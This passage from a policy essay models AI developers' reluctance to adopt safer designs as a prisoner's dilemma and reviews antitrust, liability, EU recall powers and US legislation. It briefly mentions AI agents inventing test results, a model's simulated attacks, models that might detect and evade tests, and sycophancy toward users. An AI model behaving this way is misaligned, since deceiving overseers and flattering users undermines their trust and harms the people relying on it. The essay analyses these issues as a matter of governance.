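Both companies would rather both switched than neither. But if B switches, A gets 9 by keeping the old design and only 5 by switching. If B keeps it, A gets 0 by keeping it too and −4 by switching. A is better off not switching whatever B does, B is in the same position, and so neither switches. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company will switch without regard to its rival only if

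$$s > c + \ell$$

Paying for the research isn't enough to change the outcome here. Even if public money, like the funding Canada and Germany have promised LawZero, covered all of $c$, a company that switched alone would still end up at −1.

Repetition helps more. Suppose the companies face this choice with every new generation of models, and each will switch as long as the other always has. A company that breaks the pattern gets 9 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps to it gets 5 every time. If it values each generation at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, cooperation pays when

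$$\frac{5}{1-\delta} \ge 9$$

or when $\delta$ is at least 4/9. That isn't a demanding condition, but it assumes that each company can see what the other is training, and that no single generation gives a lead too large to recover from. Many people in AI doubt the second assumption.

Jackson thought Anthropic might take advantage of any delay at OpenAI. He also thought Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which he describes as trailing, had huge incentives to push past safety concerns. A company that is behind risks losing fewer customers and has more to win over.

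Anthropic's conduct fits the game. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' dangerous abilities, whatever other companies did. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement's organisers criticise the company for this decision.

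A company would make the same decision whether it expected its rivals to carry on or just wanted to keep growing, so the case doesn't show that the game is the right explanation. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against that explanation, since OpenAI acted alone. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which kept $\ell$ small.

### Agreeing to slow down

Companies could escape the dilemma by agreeing to switch together, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

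The subscribers have a difficult case if their only evidence is public statements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not support a claim without facts that suggest an agreement. Executives can each say that slowing down would be wise without having agreed to slow down.

An explicit pact would be much riskier, and good intentions might not be a legal defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on its engineers bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. If developers jointly agreed to withhold more capable models for the public's safety, plaintiffs would probably cite that case.

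Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable because they suit different kinds of cooperation. Companies can share test results or fund research together at fairly low legal risk, and since 1984 Congress has required courts to judge joint research by its overall effects on competition. An agreement on when to release models, or on which designs to stop selling, would resolve the dilemma but might need a waiver.

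Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for joint research into safer designs, but it might not give a company's lawyers enough confidence to approve a joint promise to withdraw products that earn billions of dollars a month.

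### When safety pays

The dilemma depends on the assumption that a safer model loses customers, which may be wrong. A business that lets an agent handle its accounts will pay for one that doesn't invent test results. OpenAI evidently believes that safety attracts customers, since it advertised GPT-6 Astra's alignment at launch. In the example, if the loss of customers from switching alone were less than 1 instead of 5, each company would switch without waiting for the other.

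But customers reward the kind of safety they can see. They notice a deleted file within the hour, but not a slightly lower chance of a disaster that has never happened, and most of the people such a disaster would hurt aren't customers. Market pressure will therefore probably lead developers to reduce false reports, but it gives little reason to expect them to adopt a new training objective.

Lawsuits can give a company a financial reason to retire a model that its users still like, whatever the courts decide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Seven more suits followed in November, alleging that the company had released GPT-4o too soon and despite warnings that it flattered users.

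In many American states, someone who claims a product's design is defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. Courts are still working out how far this applies to AI. If it does, the first company to sell a safer design gives plaintiffs an argument against every company that keeps the old one. Suppose this adds a cost of 5 for a company that keeps the old design when its rival has switched. That company then gets 4, less than the 5 it would get by switching too. Each company would now switch if it expected the other to, so a credible promise might be enough to get both to switch. Neither would want to go first, because a company that switches alone still gets −4.

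### The European power to recall a model

The European Union can remove a model even if its provider does not volunteer to withdraw it. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Restriction limits who can get the model, withdrawal stops further supply, and recall takes the model away from existing users, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

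These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the obligations they enforce (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It isn't clear that the Commission has yet used its power to withdraw or recall any model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply with the Act.

An early recall seems unlikely. The European Commission says its AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and it expected these to continue and perhaps intensify after August. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as measures for serious cases. A finding like AISI's about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks might lead the Commission to demand a mitigation. OpenAI would presumably answer that it already has one in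 the safeguards that AISI had switched off.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company that expected to lose a fifth of its revenue for four months while it retrained would lose more than twice the maximum fine by withdrawing the model. The fine alone might not persuade it to withdraw, though few companies would want to defy the Commission openly in such a large market. The order would also apply only in the EU, so the company could keep selling the model elsewhere.

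### American laws and proposals

The United States has no general federal law like Article 93, and the proposals before Congress differ widely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. A critical article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), argues that the bill would cover models already on sale. If so, it would force more withdrawals than any other proposal here.

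In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

Anthropic has circulated a much weaker bill of its own, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A government could rarely prove this before the harm began, because it is hard to establish whether a model has a fault at all. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

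The best-known state laws don't provide for withdrawing a model. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and banned them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's legislature also passed a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, in its RAISE Act, but dropped it in amendments agreed with the governor, which brought the law close to California's.

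### Laws that would require a different design

A regulator can't ensure a safer model just by removing the existing one from the market, because the developer can repair the same base model and apply to sell it again. The developer has the same option after cancelling a release voluntarily.

| Law or proposal | Could it remove a model? | Would it require a different design? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | Yes, from the EU market | No |
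| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Yes | It would forbid some systems without prescribing others |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Yes, if the developer avoided testing | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill (circulated) | Only after proof of imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (signed) | No | No |

The European law contains one indirect route to a new design. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider under scrutiny can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding, much as it does in competition cases. For example, a developer could offer to filter the pretraining data of its next base model. Such a commitment would bind only the developer that chose to offer it.

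A legislature could also require a result and let companies choose the method. In 1970 the US Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut some exhaust pollutants by 90% within about five years, which no car on sale could do. After some delay, most American manufacturers met interim limits by patching the existing design with catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust of an ordinary engine. Honda met the limits without a converter by redesigning how its engine burned fuel.

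An AI law of this kind might forbid the sale of any model whose developer can't show, to a high standard, that it won't break into other computers. Russell wants a similar rule. Developers would first try to meet it with monitors and further training. If Russell is right that testing could never satisfy the standard, they would have to find another design or stop selling. The rule would also apply to every company. In the two-developer example, any penalty above 4 for keeping the old design makes switching the better choice, whatever the rival does.

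Compliance would be hard to measure. An inspector can test a car's emissions with a probe in the exhaust pipe, and cars don't usually detect the test and cut their emissions during it, although Volkswagen's did for years before regulators found out. For AI models, regulators would have to rely on the same tests that left METR unable to rule out a hidden fault. They would also have to decide what to do if no available design could pass. Banning every design would be a very different decision from requiring a replacement, and legislators would probably face heavy pressure to lower the standard instead.
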